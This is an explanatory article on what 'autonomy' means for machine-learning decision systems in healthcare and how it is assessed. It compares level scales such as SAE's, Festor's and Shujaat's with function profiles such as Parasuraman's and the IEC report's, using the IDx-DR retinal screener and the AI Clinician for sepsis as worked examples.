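# Autonomy in machine-learning decision systems for healthcare: what it means and how it is assessed

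## What these systems do and the two meanings of autonomy

A machine-learning decision system in healthcare is software that takes in data about a patient and produces an output for use in their care, such as a diagnosis, an estimate of risk, or a recommended dose. Sometimes it changes the treatment directly. The input may be an image, a set of laboratory results and vital signs, or a large part of an electronic health record. An algorithm fits a rule, called a model, to records of past patients, and the system applies that rule to new patients. In older medical software, programmers wrote the rule themselves.

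Most of these systems are clinical decision support systems, which give a clinician information or recommendations for a decision about a patient. For example, some software finds signs of stroke in a brain scan and alerts a physician. Research papers describe many more such systems than hospitals use. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) notes that models perform well on old data but that few have been used prospectively with a check on whether care changed. A smaller group of systems works without a clinician reading the case, or controls a device directly. People in the field call these systems "autonomous", but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

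### Two ways of learning

In supervised learning, developers give the algorithm many examples, each paired with the right answer, or label. The algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the model then predicts labels for new cases. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of recognising skin tumours in photographs. The output is a single judgement about the patient's condition, which an examiner can mark right or wrong.

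Reinforcement learning suits problems that require a sequence of decisions when the correct decisions aren't known. The algorithm learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the patient. It searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, where each term is the reward at one step and later rewards are usually discounted a little. Festor and colleagues use the treatment of sepsis, a severe complication of infection, as their clinical example. Large volumes of fluid may help a patient's circulation now but raise the risk of kidney failure later, so a policy based on total reward can reject a dose that looks good for the next hour.

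Fluid management in sepsis illustrates the difference between prediction and reinforcement learning. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes early predictive work that used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to forecast fluid needs on the second day. Reinforcement learning is used to recommend how much fluid the doctor should give, and Festor and colleagues argue that it can in principle find better decisions than the imperfect ones in its training records. In practice, trial and error on patients would be unethical, so the algorithm has to learn from the treatments that clinicians happened to give, and the records do not show what a different dose would have done.

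### A retinal screener and a sepsis adviser

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, detects it in photographs of the eye. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine. A member of staff at a primary care office, with four hours of training and no earlier experience of eye photography, takes two pictures of each eye. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the four pictures are good enough. If they are not, the operator tries again, and after three failed attempts widens the pupils with drops. Once the pictures are good enough, a second algorithm reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy. No specialist looks at the pictures. The primary care provider refers patients with a positive result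 to an eye specialist, who examines them and decides about treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in 2018, partly on the results of a trial that the manufacturer funded. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Its competitors now include AEYE-DS, which Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated in three trials in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

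In sepsis, the body's response to an infection goes wrong and organs begin to fail. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the right balance between the two. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to address this problem. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a reinforcement learning agent. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020), the system takes 48 features from the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, in broad bands, for each four-hour window. The clinician then acts, and is free to ignore the recommendation. In early 2019, the developers wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for use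 as a medical device. Studies have since moved it closer to clinical use. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records a "passive evaluation" in working intensive care units, and Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes a study in which the software runs in real time and intensive-care doctors evaluate it.

### Four steps from the world to a prediction

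*Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) divides the building and use of a machine-learning system into four steps: the world, knowledge representation, the model and prediction. It acknowledges that other divisions are possible, but this one is useful because people make choices at every step. In the retinal case, the developers had made most of these choices before the first patient was photographed.

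At the step called the world, developers scope the task by deciding which part of reality the system will deal with, for which people, and for what purpose. IDx-DR is for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Its threshold, "more than mild", matches the point where American ophthalmologists' guidelines move from yearly follow-up to evaluation for treatment. Other eye diseases fall outside the task, and the trial did not set out to measure how well the system finds them, because the case for detecting them early is weaker. Eleven participants in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them got the result "not detected". That result may well have been correct for retinopathy, but the system has no output for any other condition.

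Knowledge representation turns that part of reality into data, through decisions about what to measure, whom to sample and how to label the examples. IDx-DR represents the retina as four flat photographs and reduces a clinical severity scale with many levels to two classes. Level 35 or above counts as positive, as does swelling at the centre of the retina, and the worse eye determines the patient's class. The developers also prepared more than a million small image patches to train the software to recognise the separate signs of the disease. This representation leaves out information available to the expert readers who supplied the trial's reference diagnoses, because they worked from stereoscopic photographs that covered more than twice the area. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the manufacturer's later version for a handheld camera, which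 uses a single picture of each eye. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues see the labels as the sensitive point, because they fix the set of possible outputs, and a user may come to assume that no other options exist.

The model step covers choosing an algorithm, training it and deciding how to measure its success. The makers of IDx-DR built separate detectors for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and added an algorithm that combines the detectors' outputs into one result. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, a type of layered model suited to images. The makers could instead have trained one network to go straight from image to diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues defend their use of separate detectors by arguing that the bulges, bleeding and deposits look the same across ethnic groups, which should lower the risk of bias. The makers also set the threshold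 for a positive result and locked the system before the trial, so it did not keep learning from the patients it screened.

Prediction covers the use of the finished model on new patients and the effects of that use. The choices at this step are practical, such as who operates the camera, who receives the result, where patients with a positive result go, and what happens to those whose pictures stay too poor to read. This step also includes slower effects. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues warn of deskilling, the gradual loss of competence in people who leave a judgement to software. The danger is probably small for primary care staff, few of whom read retinal images anyway, but it looks larger for intensive-care doctors, who decide about fluids every day.

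### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do. System autonomy is the extent to which a system reaches or carries out decisions without human involvement. A highly automated system can have little autonomy. In one type of anaesthetic system that Festor and colleagues discuss, the anaesthetist specifies how much of the drug should be present in a part of the body, and the software adjusts the flow to reach that level while the anaesthetist watches and can take over. This system has little autonomy because a person has set its goal exactly. Festor and colleagues write that autonomy arises when a system is "not directly working to precisely-defined human specification".

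Sources disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins, and the retinal screener is a borderline case. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) classes diagnostic tools as "automated rather than autonomous", because a clinician interprets the output and makes the final decision. It concludes that no system in healthcare yet operates autonomously and makes informed decisions in complex environments, although the FDA had authorised IDx-DR five years earlier. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of autonomy. Abràmoff and colleagues define it as a use that "removes the requirement for review by human experts", and their system fits that definition. If autonomy requires informed decisions in complex environments, sorting photographs into two classes may be too narrow a task to qualify. *Artificial intelligence in retinal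 care*, a 2026 review, likewise stresses that such screeners select patients for referral and do not make final diagnoses.

Some of the disagreement is factual. In the same British report, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko states that a human expert reviews the outputs of all current systems. This is not true of IDx-DR, since no eye specialist has to check its negative results. The National Engineering Policy Centre also points out that developers lock today's models before use, but that has little bearing on whether a system decides alone, since IDx-DR was locked and still returned its results without a human reader.

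### Whose autonomy?

In healthcare, human autonomy is the capacity of a clinician or patient to make informed decisions that are their own. According to Subías-Beltrán and colleagues, exercising it requires adequate information, a set of options to choose from (the decision space) and the freedom to choose. Retinal screening and sepsis advice both suggest that a system can gain autonomy without reducing the autonomy of the people around it.

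According to a figure cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how LumineticsCore reads the images and returns a result at the point of care, with no specialist or remote reading service involved. A patient who would otherwise have waited for a specialist therefore learns during an ordinary visit whether she needs one, and is better informed when deciding what to do. This benefit to patients' autonomy is argued rather than measured, because the trial tested only accuracy. The argument also assumes that the patient agreed to the test and can get the follow-up appointment.

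Software that only gives advice can still narrow a clinician's options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis, with advice from a model that ranks treatments by predicted mortality. The model advises on the same decision as the AI Clinician, but is a different system. One group saw only "options to avoid", the one to three treatments with the highest predicted mortality. The researchers expected less prescriptive formats like this one to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. But when the advice was poor and warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice. The finding comes from a secondary analysis of written cases, and this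 group's decisions were not significantly worse overall than those of unaided physicians, so it provides little evidence of harm to patients.

Narrowing a clinician's options takes away little of value if the discarded options are bad. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, hope that their approach will reduce the wide variation in sepsis treatment to a more rational set of choices. But the clinician may be unable to tell whether the discarded options are bad. Habli and colleagues observe that a clinician who uses the AI Clinician keeps the final decision but hands over the interpretation of the data. For example, a doctor might disregard a wildly abnormal blood result as a laboratory error, while the software may treat it as accurate.

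Calling one system "more autonomous" than another can mean different things, depending on which of five main views of autonomy is used. The first treats autonomy as a level, a single rank on an ordered scale that depends on what the human still does. The second uses a profile instead, rating each function of a decision separately, from gathering information to carrying out the choice. Payers, regulators and lawmakers tend to hold the third view, which treats autonomy as a category determined by what the system outputs and who is responsible for it. The fourth defines autonomy as how much the system works out for itself, beyond what people specified. The fifth comes from bioethics and treats autonomy as belonging to clinicians and patients, so a system can support or reduce it.

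## Autonomy as a level set by what the human still does

Before a hospital lets software adjust a patient's drugs, someone has to decide whether a doctor must stay and watch it or can work elsewhere and come when called. People who treat autonomy as a level start from that decision and justify their approach on safety grounds. Every system makes mistakes, and the harm a mistake does depends largely on whether a person notices it in time, so a hospital can't decide how to staff a system from accuracy figures alone. A level is a single number that ranks systems by who watches, who decides and who acts as the backup. It leaves out a great deal, but engineers, doctors and purchasing departments can all use it, and they can sometimes tell from a move to the next level that somebody has stopped watching.

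### The scale for cars

The medical scales borrow from J3016, a scale for road vehicles that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is a revised edition. The scale's levels depend on how a person and an automated system divide the work of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to hazards. Another job, called the fallback, is to take over or bring the car to a safe stop when something fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for, such as road type and weather.

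At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain, and the person in the seat can stop supervising but must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the system also handles the fallback, so the person becomes a passenger. At level 5 the domain has no limits.

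The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the system is designed to do, because SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it. A level 3 driver who falls asleep is still the designated fallback. At levels 1 to 4, an accurate description must also state the domain the system is designed for. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology. The levels describe different divisions of work, and level 4 is not "better" than level 3. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because automated cars follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern themselves.

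### From cars to clinics

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak adapted the scheme for medical AI in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (2020). *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary of the proposal, presents it as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list its five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The last three names match SAE's levels 3, 4 and 5, and the first two cover software that only informs or advises. A system's level depends on who monitors the patient and responds, which decision-maker serves as the backup, and how specific the clinical domain and the patient population are. This last factor plays the same role as the operational design domain in driving.

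Other writers have adapted the idea to single specialties. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) keeps SAE's six levels. At level 2, software can sort scans by urgency, but a radiologist must approve every diagnosis before it is final. At level 3, the software diagnoses alone under conditions that match its training, with a radiologist available to override it. At level 4, it needs human help only in complex cases, and at level 5 it handles everything from first diagnosis to written report. All four authors work for a company that makes radiology AI, and they treat the levels as stages of progress, with obstacles to overcome before reaching each one. SAE International rejects that reading of its own scale. The authors do not fully follow it either, since they conclude by predicting that human radiologists will keep the final decision.

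### Five levels of dosing

Festor and colleagues define levels of autonomy from 0 to 4 and illustrate each with an AI that doses drugs. For their own system, the AI Clinician, the drugs would be the fluids and vasopressors given in sepsis.

Level 0 is standard care, in which doctors choose the doses with no AI. It is the baseline for judging the performance and safety of the higher levels.

At level 1, clinicians can see the AI's recommended dose and can disregard it. Festor and colleagues compare this to satellite navigation, which a driver can ignore and follow maps and road signs instead. The demands on the AI are low because the team should be able to work without it and a malfunction should have little effect on decisions. The AI Clinician is at level 1 as long as it only makes recommendations.

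At level 2, the AI changes the doses while a doctor continually checks them and can take over at any time. Either a pump or a person may deliver the dose. The important change from level 1 is that the AI decides the dose and the doctor's job is to catch its errors.

At level 3, the AI changes the doses without continuous oversight and alerts a human when it is very uncertain. Festor and colleagues cite mechanical ventilators that adapt to the patient by themselves, to speed up weaning from the machine, as an existing example outside sepsis.

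Level 4 has no human backup, so the AI must handle every situation within its defined scope. In 2021 Festor and colleagues considered this unrealistic for drug dosing and questioned whether it would ever be desirable in healthcare.

At level 3, unlike at the lower levels, the system must detect when its own output may be wrong. At level 2 the doctor makes that judgement, because she sees both the patient and the dose and can notice when they do not fit. At level 3 she is elsewhere and comes only if the system alerts her. Suppose a patient with sepsis also has a rare heart condition that hardly appears in the training records. The model can still compute a dose, and unless the software detects that the case is unfamiliar, nobody will question the dose before he receives it. High average accuracy does not remove this danger. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial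 intelligence in dentistry*, points out that an accurate system can still have badly calibrated confidence scores, meaning that it is wrong more often than the scores indicate. If it is overconfident in unfamiliar cases, the clinician may step in too late.

At Level 3, the hospital also needs someone who can respond in time. Festor and colleagues accept that a human who is not watching will respond with some delay, as long as the delay is acceptable for the task. A few minutes might be acceptable when fluids are being adjusted slowly, but dangerous when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

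Festor and colleagues hold that a system's level of autonomy exists only relative to a task and an environment. The definition of level 4 refers to "every situation within its defined scope", so a simple machine can reach level 4 if its scope is narrow enough, as the airport shuttle does. The consequences of failure also vary, and they compare a robot that mows a lawn badly with a car that drifts out of its lane on a motorway. Even within one hospital, a dosing system that needs only an on-call doctor in intensive care, where monitors track blood pressure continuously, might need constant supervision on a ward where nurses measure it every few hours. The description "a level 3 system" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the drug, the patients and the ward.

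### A checklist from dentistry

Shujaat gives the most detailed instructions for assigning a level, using a six-level scale. At level 1, software assists a clinician, for example by marking findings on an X-ray. At level 2, it makes recommendations that a clinician must approve. At level 3, it carries out a predefined task under supervision after the clinician starts it. At level 4, it plans and carries out multi-step work, which clinicians check at set points. At level 5, it works from start to finish without real-time supervision. Shujaat's only example of level 5 is theoretical, a mobile dental unit in a remote area.

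These numbers differ from those of Festor and colleagues, so a level means little unless its scale is named. Advice is level 2 on the dental scale but level 1 on Festor's. Shujaat's level 3, where a dentist supervises and can interrupt, looks more like Festor's level 2.

An assessor using Shujaat's checklist rates each component of a product separately on five dimensions: whether it can carry out clinical actions independently, how much decision authority the clinician has delegated to it, how humans oversee it, how its clinical operating domain is limited, and how reversible and serious a failure would be. The clinical operating domain, the dental counterpart of SAE's domain, covers the setting, the type of patient, the procedure, the available imaging, contraindications and the period in which a clinician can still reverse a step. Shujaat suggests that systems for children may need extra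 safeguards, partly because children move more during imaging and their bite is still developing, and that this may limit how much autonomy such systems can safely have.

His main example is a product for dental implants, the artificial roots that dentists fix into the jawbone. One component outlines the anatomy on a scan and proposes the boundaries to the dentist. Another, a robot, guides the drill along a path that the dentist has approved. The checklist gives these answers:

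| Question | Outlining software | Drill-guiding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Can it carry out a clinical action itself? | No | Yes, after the dentist starts it |
| Must a clinician approve first? | Always | Yes, before the delegated step |
| What does the clinician do? | Reviews the proposed outline | Supervises and can interrupt |
| Can it change the clinical environment? | No | Yes, within strict limits |
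| What is its domain? | A defined planning task | Set implant sites, imaging types and eligible patients |
| Can the clinic reverse a failure? | Usually | Partly |
| Level | 2 | 3 |

The answer on reversibility is open to dispute, because the checklist pairs level 3 with partly reversible failures and level 5 with failures that may be irreversible, yet Shujaat himself calls the drilling steps irreversible. When the dimensions point to different levels, the assessor defaults to the component's highest level of delegated execution within its domain. The robot executes a path that the dentist chose and can interrupt, so it stays at level 3. This default makes the checklist easier to apply, but it gives the danger of the procedure little influence on the level. Shujaat therefore advises clinics to read the level together with a separate assessment of the task's risk.

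The default should also stop a company from labelling a whole product level 2 because most of its parts only advise. Software that automatically sends an approved surgical-guide design for manufacture is also at level 3, because execution does not have to involve a robot. Shujaat describes the checklist as preliminary and reports no validation of it, including no test of whether two assessors would reach the same level.

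### From a level to a safety case

Assigning a level is useful only if it has consequences. Festor and colleagues cite a general principle of safety engineering that more complex and more autonomous systems need stricter safety requirements. Shujaat asks for different kinds of evidence at different levels. For systems that assist or advise, he asks for tests on past data against expert judgement and studies of how clinicians respond to the output. Before a system starts to act, he wants it to run alongside clinicians without influencing care. At level 3 he wants prospective studies that record safety, how often supervisors interrupt the system and how much work supervision takes. At level 4 he also asks for patients' outcomes, complication rates and surveillance after release.

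Developers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured, documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Festor and colleagues are developing one for the AI Clinician, and they expect its evidence and arguments to vary with the system's intended level of autonomy and the hospital's readiness for it.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes its six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Before the first stage, developers establish what the whole system, including its users and setting, must do to be safe. At each stage, they produce evidence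 and fit it into a standard pattern that links a safety claim to its context and support. The six partial arguments together form the safety case.

A level of autonomy can enter this process through the requirements for the whole system. For example, one hazard of a sepsis dosing system intended for level 3 is that it gives too much fluid to a patient unlike those in its training data while no doctor is watching. The developers would turn this hazard into a requirement on the model, such as flagging at least a stated share of these patients. They would then check that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to support the requirement, and log the choices they make in training. They would verify the model on data that the development team had not seen, and at deployment they would check that the alert reaches a doctor quickly enough. At level 1 the same hazard exists,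 but a doctor decides on every dose, so the argument could rely more on her judgement and would need evidence that she exercises it.

Current practice seems to fall short of this. Laher and colleagues held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both companies inferred safety mainly from performance. The second, for example, wanted its model to have an area under the curve above 0.80. This metric measures how well a model ranks patients who will have an event above those who will not. Neither company explicitly derived safety requirements for its model from those of the wider system. Good average performance is not enough to show that a model is safe, because it can hide poor results in one group of patients.

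Laher and colleagues conclude that AMLAS suits healthcare if developers receive additional guidance. They also find that it lacks detail on monitoring and changing a model after deployment, and that it gives the hospital no explicit role in deployment. The sample was only two companies, and the programme that developed AMLAS also funded the review, so the review's favourable conclusion is weaker evidence than its account of the gaps.

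### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A car's automated system steers and brakes, whereas most clinical software produces text, a score or a marked image. SAE International excludes from its scale systems that only inform, alert or warn the driver, reasoning that they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. By that rule, most clinical decision support systems would have no level. The medical scales therefore had to include systems that give advice, but they are still based on the assumption that advice does not change the human's role.

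That assumption is doubtful. Festor and colleagues expect a malfunction at level 1 to have little effect on decisions, but in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, poor advice made physicians much less likely to choose the treatments it advised against. Shujaat partly acknowledges the problem by listing automation bias among the risks of level 2. If advice can influence decisions this much, a scale based only on who has the final say will rank some influential systems too low.

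The retinal screener IDx-DR raises a different difficulty. It does not treat patients, so an assessor could classify its output as only information. But no specialist checks a negative result, and the patient may go home because of it. The screener belongs near the bottom of a scale if that result counts as advice, or near the top if it counts as a decision, and the comparison with steering and braking does not settle which it is.

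Verdicchio and Perin object to treating the relationship as one between a single clinician and a single AI. They find it hard to speak of an algorithm's autonomy when so many people have shaped its instructions. Their example is software that looks for malformations of the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. A scanner takes an image, another company's program cleans it up, and the software rescales it to match an atlas of the average brain. Researchers have chosen which measurements to use, and programmers have written the classifier that compares them with those of earlier patients. A fault at any of these points could cause a malformation to be missed. For instance, the rescaling could hide it before the image reaches the classifier. With deep learning, the people who set the network's structure and those who supply its training data also shape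 the algorithm.

This example weakens the idea that a human check makes a system safe. A clinician who reviews the final image cannot see what an earlier step removed. She can also introduce an error, as in Verdicchio and Perin's case where the software correctly reports a malformation and the clinician overrules it. The autonomy level indicates that she is involved, but not whether she has the information to improve the result.

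Defenders of levels can answer much of this objection by claiming less for levels. SAE International presents its scale as a convention for describing who does what while a system is running. The scale sets no requirements for the system and does not judge how well it performs. Used this way, levels are still informative when many people are involved upstream. Cars have many suppliers too, and a driver still needs to know whether to watch the road. Upstream faults belong in the safety case, where AMLAS has separate stages for data, training and verification. The objection does apply to any scheme that infers responsibility directly from the level, as Verdicchio and Perin say Bitterman and colleagues do when they divide liability between the clinician and the developer.

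A level describes what people are supposed to do, even when they don't do it. If a doctor who should be checking every dose is busy with other patients, the system remains at level 2, just as a sleeping driver remains the fallback. Some object that this ignores what people actually do, but a fixed role lets the hospital count the doctor's absence as a failure of supervision. If the level rose whenever attention lapsed, nobody could tell a design that permits absence from a lapse by the person on duty. This defence works only if someone also measures whether the supervision takes place, because the level doesn't include that information.

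The defenders have less to say about advice. They can add a level for it, as the medical scales do, but the level does not show how strongly the advice steers the clinician or how much the system worked out for itself. In Festor and colleagues' own examples, an anaesthetic pump that works to a target set by the anaesthetist is at level 2, because it controls the flow of the drug. The AI Clinician, which works out a treatment strategy that no doctor specified, is at level 1 as long as it only recommends. This order is right for deciding who has to watch the drug being given, but wrong as a ranking of how much each machine contributes to the treatment decision.

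## Autonomy as a profile across the functions of a decision

A profile replaces the single rank with a separate rating for each function in deciding on and delivering a patient's treatment: collecting information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The anaesthetic pump rates high on doing and low on choosing. The AI Clinician rates high on interpreting and zero on doing, as long as it only recommends treatment. Proponents of profiles argue that hospitals most need to know which tasks staff still have to do, and that a single number leaves this out.

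When a surgical robot is rated "level 4" for autonomy, a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether the surgeon or the machine made the plan. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, puts laser eye surgery at level 4 of a six-level scale because the lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a 2024 review, reserves level 4 for robots that generate possible plans for the patient, select the best one, and carry it out after the surgeon approves. A laser that follows the surgeon's parameters does none of that planning.

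### From ten levels to four functions

The idea of describing autonomy as a profile grew out of a scale that used a single number. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* (Lopes, Faria and Santos, 2024) describes the ten levels of autonomy that the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed. At level 1 the person has full control. Between levels 2 and 4 the machine goes from listing possible actions to recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the machine acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 it determines whether to inform anyone. At level 10 it acts without informing the user.

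The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern how far the system narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission to act, and levels 7 to 10 mostly concern reporting afterwards. No level covers gathering or interpreting data, so two systems that each recommend one dose are both at level 4, even if one relies on figures a nurse typed in and the other reads the whole record by itself.

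Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the levels but applied them to four functions separately:

- Information acquisition is getting the data, such as a blood pressure reading.
- Information analysis is working out what the data mean, for example by estimating the patient's risk of death.
- Decision selection is choosing a course of action.
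- Action implementation is carrying it out.

A system can be at a different level for each function. The AI Clinician, used as an adviser, would be near the top for acquisition and analysis, at level 4 for selection and at level 1 for implementation. Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as a design tool. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because they believed that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. An intensive care unit could use the model to decide, for example, to automate analysis fully but still require a nurse to set the pump.

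There is some evidence that healthcare software develops unevenly across the functions. Lopes and colleagues reviewed 43 studies, published between 2006 and 2022, of healthcare systems that predict events or recommend actions. They assigned high levels of autonomy mainly to the components that predict, and lower levels to those that recommend actions, because users kept responsibility for the decision. In terms of the four functions, the systems had more autonomy in analysis than in selection.

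This general pattern is plausible, but the individual ratings behind it deserve little weight. Lopes and colleagues list three conditions for each level and require a system to meet only one of them. One condition, access to data for evaluating the situation, is the same for every level from 2 to 10, and all three are the same for levels 7 to 10. Taken literally, these conditions cannot determine a system's level, so the reviewers must have relied on their own judgement. They also had to rate predictions on a scale whose upper half concerns actions rather than predictions.

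### Functions in use and steps in building

The four functions look similar to the four pipeline steps. Acquisition, like knowledge representation, concerns data. The model does the analysis, and selection and implementation belong to prediction. Only the first step, the world, has no obvious counterpart among the functions.

Despite the resemblance, the functions describe only a system in use, while the steps also cover how people built it. All four functions take place within the prediction step and are repeated for every patient, whereas developers finish the other three steps beforehand. The AI Clinician acquires 48 features from a patient's record without help, but a high rating for acquisition does not cover how its developers chose those 48 features.

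Some of the most serious limits of a system come from these earlier steps. For example, the makers of IDx-DR left glaucoma out of its task, and an assessor could not detect this omission by rating the four functions. Nor could the assessor detect labels that reflect a bad clinical habit, or training records with few patients from one ethnic group. To learn what people fixed in advance, an assessor needs to examine the pipeline steps as well as the profile.

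### The international report on medical equipment

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide standards body, has published its own version of the profile. Its technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), usually cited as TR 60601-4-1, advises manufacturers on managing the risks and usability of equipment with a "degree of autonomy". Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, quote its definition of that phrase, a taxonomy "based on the properties and capabilities" of the equipment "related to autonomy". The definition is nearly circular, and the phrase is better explained by the four functions a machine can perform: monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and executing it.

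The IEC report began as work on robots. IEC first expected a degree of autonomy to distinguish medical robots from other equipment, but found that although all medical robots have one, so does plenty of ordinary medical equipment. IEC also advises care with the word "autonomous", which it defines as having full autonomy. It complains that people use the word for a "high" degree of autonomy without specifying how high.

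The older model of Parasuraman and colleagues has two functions for information and one for choosing, while IEC has one for information, monitoring, and splits choosing into generating options and selecting among them. The split is useful in medicine because a doctor may be good at judging a treatment that they might never have thought of. But having only one information function makes it harder to distinguish a device that only measures blood pressure from one that also interprets it.

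An annex gives three ways of classifying a device. The descriptive method describes the division of work in words. The binary method gives each function one of two values. The weighted method grades the four functions more finely, with a separate diagram for each. IEC sells the report, and the free preview lists the methods but stops before the scoring rules and weights. Another annex applies the classification to six kinds of equipment, including a powered exoskeleton for the legs, a robot for reshaping bone and an automated external defibrillator. For image-guided radiotherapy equipment, IEC uses both the descriptive and binary methods.

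### Three worked profiles

On the simplest reading, a binary method scores a function 1 if the machine performs it for the individual patient and 0 otherwise. IEC's rule may separate the two scores differently, but this version is enough to show how such a method works.

For IDx-DR, monitoring means examining the retina. A staff member points the camera, but the software judges whether the pictures are good enough and then looks for signs of disease. The operator can't interpret the pictures, so the machine gets 1 for monitoring. An assessor who thought taking the pictures was the main part of monitoring could reasonably give it 0.

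The screener scores 0 for generating options because its developers fixed the same two possible results for every patient years before. Nobody in the clinic generates options either, so the 0 does not mean that a person there does the job.

Selecting gets 1, since the software picks one of the two results and no specialist has to check it. The National Engineering Policy Centre and the makers of IDx-DR disagree on this point. The machine selects if the decision is whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, but a clinician selects if the decision is what treatment she should have. The profile narrows the dispute to one function and what counts as the decision, though it does not settle it. Executing gets 0 either way, because people refer the patient and treat her.

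When the AI Clinician works as an adviser, it gets 1 for monitoring, because it reads and interprets the record, and 1 for generating, because it proposes doses for the individual patient. It gets 0 for selecting and executing, because the doctor chooses the dose and the staff give the drugs.

A closed-loop system measures how the patient responds and adjusts the treatment on its own. An IEC annex covers such systems and includes an example of a machine taking over each of the four functions. If the AI Clinician worked in a closed loop, sending its output straight to the pumps, it would perform all four functions.

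| Function | IDx-DR | AI Clinician as adviser | AI Clinician as closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Select | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Execute | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The screener and the adviser have the same total but need different safeguards. A hospital using the screener should worry about errors in results that no specialist reviews, while one using the adviser should worry about whether its doctors can recognise bad advice. Only the separate rows show this difference.

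The AI Clinician's developers fixed the dose bands in advance, so an assessor could argue that it doesn't generate options either. Its profile as an adviser would then have a single 1, for monitoring. That would give it the same total as the anaesthetic pump, which gets its single 1 for executing while the anaesthetist watches the patient and sets the target. Under either reading, two very different machines have the same total.

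The closed loop shows a weakness in the profile. Levels 2, 3 and 4 in the scheme of Festor and colleagues differ mainly in how closely a doctor supervises the AI. The machine does the same four jobs at each level, so all three levels score 4. If the hospital kept the same software but had a nurse set the pump by hand, the score for executing would become 0 and the total would fall to 3. Adding a nurse who follows the machine's instructions therefore lowers the autonomy score, but removing the supervising doctor doesn't change it. A descriptive account could record who supervises, but the binary score covers only what the machine does.

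### Four dimensions for robots in clinics

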